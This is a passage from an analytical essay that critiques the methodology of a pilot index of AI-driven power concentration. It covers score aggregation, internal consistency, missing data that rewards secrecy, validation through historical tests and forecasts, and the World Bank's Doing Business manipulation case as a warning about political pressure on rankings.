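A fall of nine places can result from a small change in score. A country with 85 on four drivers and 40 on polarization has an arithmetic mean of 76 and a geometric mean of 73. Switching to the geometric mean would drop it below a country with 75 on all five, and below others with scores close to 75.

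New Zealand's fall also depends on the driver that deserves the least trust. Snell and colleagues found that polarization had far lower internal consistency than the other four, meaning that its indicators do not rise and fall together much. A common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which the OECD also used for its index of fiscal advocacy. When all indicators have the same spread, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

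where k is the number of indicators and r is their average correlation. Ten indicators with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81. If the average correlation were 0.05, alpha would be 0.34. A low value may mean that the indicators are poor, or that "polarization" covers several separate things. It isn't always a fault, since the parts that make up a concept need not be correlated, but then the builders have to justify each part by the definition.

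Low consistency could also explain the pilot's most striking finding, that polarization was always the lowest of the five drivers in the top two thirds of countries and almost never the lowest in the bottom third. Snell and colleagues conclude that polarization tends to be the greatest structural weakness of democracies. But when indicators are unrelated, a country's high values on some tend to cancel its low values on others, so most countries' averages end up near the middle. Polarization scores did vary least, with a range of 32.3 points compared with about 60 for the other drivers. If every country scored around 50 on polarization, democracies would be no more polarized than dictatorships, but polarization would still be the lowest driver for a country that scored 85 on everything else and the highest for a country that scored 30.

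Snell and colleagues plan to regroup the indicators to match their statistical findings. This would make the drivers more consistent, but partly because the new groups would fit chance patterns in the data from these 27 countries. They could test the new grouping on the countries they intend to add.

Adding countries will also change the existing scores. The pilot puts each indicator on a common scale with the formula

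(value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If scores are scaled between the lowest and highest values in the data, and those values are 20 and 80, a country with 50 gets 0.5. If a country with a value of 0 joins, the same 50 becomes 0.625. The first country's score has improved even though its vulnerability has not changed. A team tracking countries over time should fix the two ends of the scale in advance.

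Stability under all these changes does not prove that the index is valid. An index built from 117 measures of wealth would probably produce a stable ranking under almost any weights, but it would still measure wealth rather than power concentration. According to the OECD handbook, robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index.

### Missing data and secrecy

The pilot averages only the indicators for which a country has data. Snell and colleagues chose not to penalise countries for missing data because so much was unavailable, and they acknowledge that this is related to a limitation of their design. They also capped missing data at 30% and estimated some missing values from neighbouring ones where they judged the gaps to be random.

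Leaving missing values out of an average can reward secrecy. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.60. If its government stops publishing the data behind the 0.1, the mean rises to 0.85. Limiting missing values to 30% doesn't remove the incentive. With seven indicators at 0.8 and three at 0.1, a government could hide the three low scores and raise its mean from 0.59 to 0.80.

Whether this matters depends on why the data are missing. A small country may lack a figure because it has no statistics office, and we can infer little from that about who holds power there. A defence ministry may withhold a figure because it would look bad. The OECD handbook notes that most methods for filling gaps assume that values aren't missing because of what they would have been, and that no statistical test can check this assumption. An estimate of a secretive army's score based on the scores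 of open ones would probably be too favourable.

The team can test how much a country's ranking improves when its government hides bad data. For each country with complete data, it can delete the worst values and recalculate the scores. If countries rise by ten places on average, the method for handling missing data needs to change.

One alternative is to publish lower and upper bounds, as the AI Pluralism Index does. The country with three indicators would then have a range from 0.57 to 0.90. A range that wide reflects the missing data accurately but may be little use for making decisions, and treating every gap as the worst case would penalize poor countries for having few statisticians. The team could record the reason for each gap and reserve the worst-case score for governments that refused a request or stopped publishing a series they used to publish. Refusals could also be a separate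 indicator, since a government's refusal to tell even an inspector with security clearance how many people control its drones suggests that checks on its power are weak.

### No past case to check against

Nobody has yet observed extreme AI-driven power concentration, so the team cannot check the index against the outcome it is meant to warn about. This makes the tests so far more important, and researchers have to rely on substitutes for a direct check.

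If the team removed the items about AI, it could score countries as they were before past seizures of power. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025) describes a dataset of events that could supply cases. The events come from case studies by university students and from Freedom House's country reports, so the test would be partly circular for an index that already uses Freedom House's ratings.

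Suppose the team scores 100 countries as they were in 2000, and leaders in 10 of them later seized power unlawfully. That makes 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one country with a seizure and one without. If the country with the seizure had the worse score in 720 pairs, the index ranked 80% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The team should run the same test on simple alternatives. If national income alone ranked 78% correctly, the index would have added little. The scores must also use only information available in 2000, so that hindsight doesn't influence them.

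For the pilot, this test would remove the 29 AI indicators and leave the 88 general ones. A good result would show that weak democracies are more likely to break down, which is useful but not new. The test would be more informative for an index whose checks existed long before AI. Historians could estimate how many people had to cooperate in past coups, such as the one in Berlin in 1920, and see whether leaders who needed fewer people succeeded more often. That relationship might change once machines can do those people's work, so a good result on past cases would be encouraging but not conclusive.

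Researchers can also test single steps in the causal chain. For example, the harm might require four steps: a government automates its police, fewer people can refuse to cooperate as a result, a leader uses the police against opponents, and the opponents cannot recover. Inspectors could test the second step with an exercise in which staff withhold their work, to see what still functions. Historical comparisons could help with the third by showing how leaders behaved after they gained forces loyal to them personally. The fourth step is the hardest to test before it happens.

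Evidence for each of the four steps supports the whole chain less strongly than it may seem to. If each step had a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. If each had a probability of 0.6, the figure would be 13%. The steps may also interact. People who would refuse in an exercise might obey in a crisis, and opponents who saw automation coming might organise earlier.

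Forecasts recorded in advance avoid the problem of hindsight, and they can test both individual expert ratings and the whole index. The team would freeze and publish the formula, and state the probability of specific events that should happen more often where scores are bad, such as a government ignoring a court ruling on an AI system. The Brier score measures the accuracy of these forecasts as the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

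Suppose 4 of 20 countries have such an event within three years. Forecasting 20% for every country would give a Brier score of 0.16. Now suppose the team had used the index to forecast 50% for six countries, three of which had an event, and 7% for the other fourteen, one of which did. The score would improve to 0.12, so the index would have helped. With only four events, though, luck could account for much of the difference, so the team would need to test the index on many countries over several years.

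A forecast can also look wrong because its warning worked. If a parliament reads the forecast and stops the automation, the predicted event doesn't happen and the Brier score gets worse. The team should therefore record how governments responded, and include some forecasts of events that happen too quickly for anyone to prevent. Even an excellent forecasting record would cover only the early and intermediate steps. It could justify trusting the index to measure whether checks are failing, but it wouldn't show how often such failures lead to permanent control.

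I think historical tests and forecasts deserve the most effort, because both can show that the index is wrong. Tests of single links are more useful for deciding what belongs in the index than for showing that the whole index works.

### Pressure on the score

An index that passes every test while nobody cares about it may fail once governments do. The best-documented case is the World Bank's Doing Business reports, which compared how easy it was to run a company in different countries. In 2019 they ranked 190 countries on 41 indicators, according to the World Bank's *Report on an Assurance Review of Data Integrity in the Production Process*. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) used some 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews to work out how staff had changed the results.

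China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. In October 2017, the finished draft of the next edition ranked it 85th, because similar countries had improved faster. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with China and other members over a capital increase. After the report's managers approved the draft for printing, aides to the Bank's president asked how China's rank could improve. Adding data from Hong Kong would have lifted it to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their average, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

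The managers then looked for data points that could reasonably be questioned and that they could revise with the least damage elsewhere. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. China's score rose by less than one point, which returned it to 78th place. Machen and colleagues do not accuse Chinese officials of improper conduct. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva rejects the findings about her role.

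Two years later, Jordan ranked first on a draft list of the most improved countries. A director told the team to find a way to move it down. When an employee checked Jordan's data and found it correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

According to BusinessWorld, an expert panel that reviewed the method heard that several governments had also pressured people outside the World Bank, including the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the data. The campaign group Eurodad criticised the Bank for taking payment to coach countries on raising their scores. After staff reported irregularities in June 2020, the Bank paused the next edition, and in 2021 it ended the series.

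An index of AI-driven power would face at least as much pressure, since a bad score might lead to inspections or limits on chip exports. It would also rate AI companies that can fund research and hire its staff. The tests in this section offer little protection against this pressure. Each change to China's data was defensible on its own, and 78th place would not have looked odd in an ordinary check of the rankings.

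The team can calculate in advance how easy such tampering would be. For each country, it would find the fewest data points that someone could change, within the range experts consider reasonable, to move the country into another band. If changing three data points is enough, those three need a second source.

The team should also publish a log of every change made after the first complete draft, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower a country's score, the probability that at least 18 of 20 late corrections would raise it would be about 1 in 5,000. But governments mostly report errors that hurt them, so even honest corrections may raise scores more often than they lower them. To balance this, the team could recheck a random sample of data points that nobody had complained about.

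The panel that reviewed Doing Business recommended a barrier between the index team and the rest of the World Bank, a permanent outside review board and an end to paid advice for rated countries. Bloomberg's *World Bank Was Advised to Overhaul Report Ranking Nations* (2021) adds that the panel wanted the Bank to drop aggregate ratings and measure practice instead of written law. Without an overall rank, a government has less to gain from altering three data points. It might still contest a single score, such as the one for its armed forces, but it would have to dispute the evidence about them and could not offset a low score with a better one for taxes.
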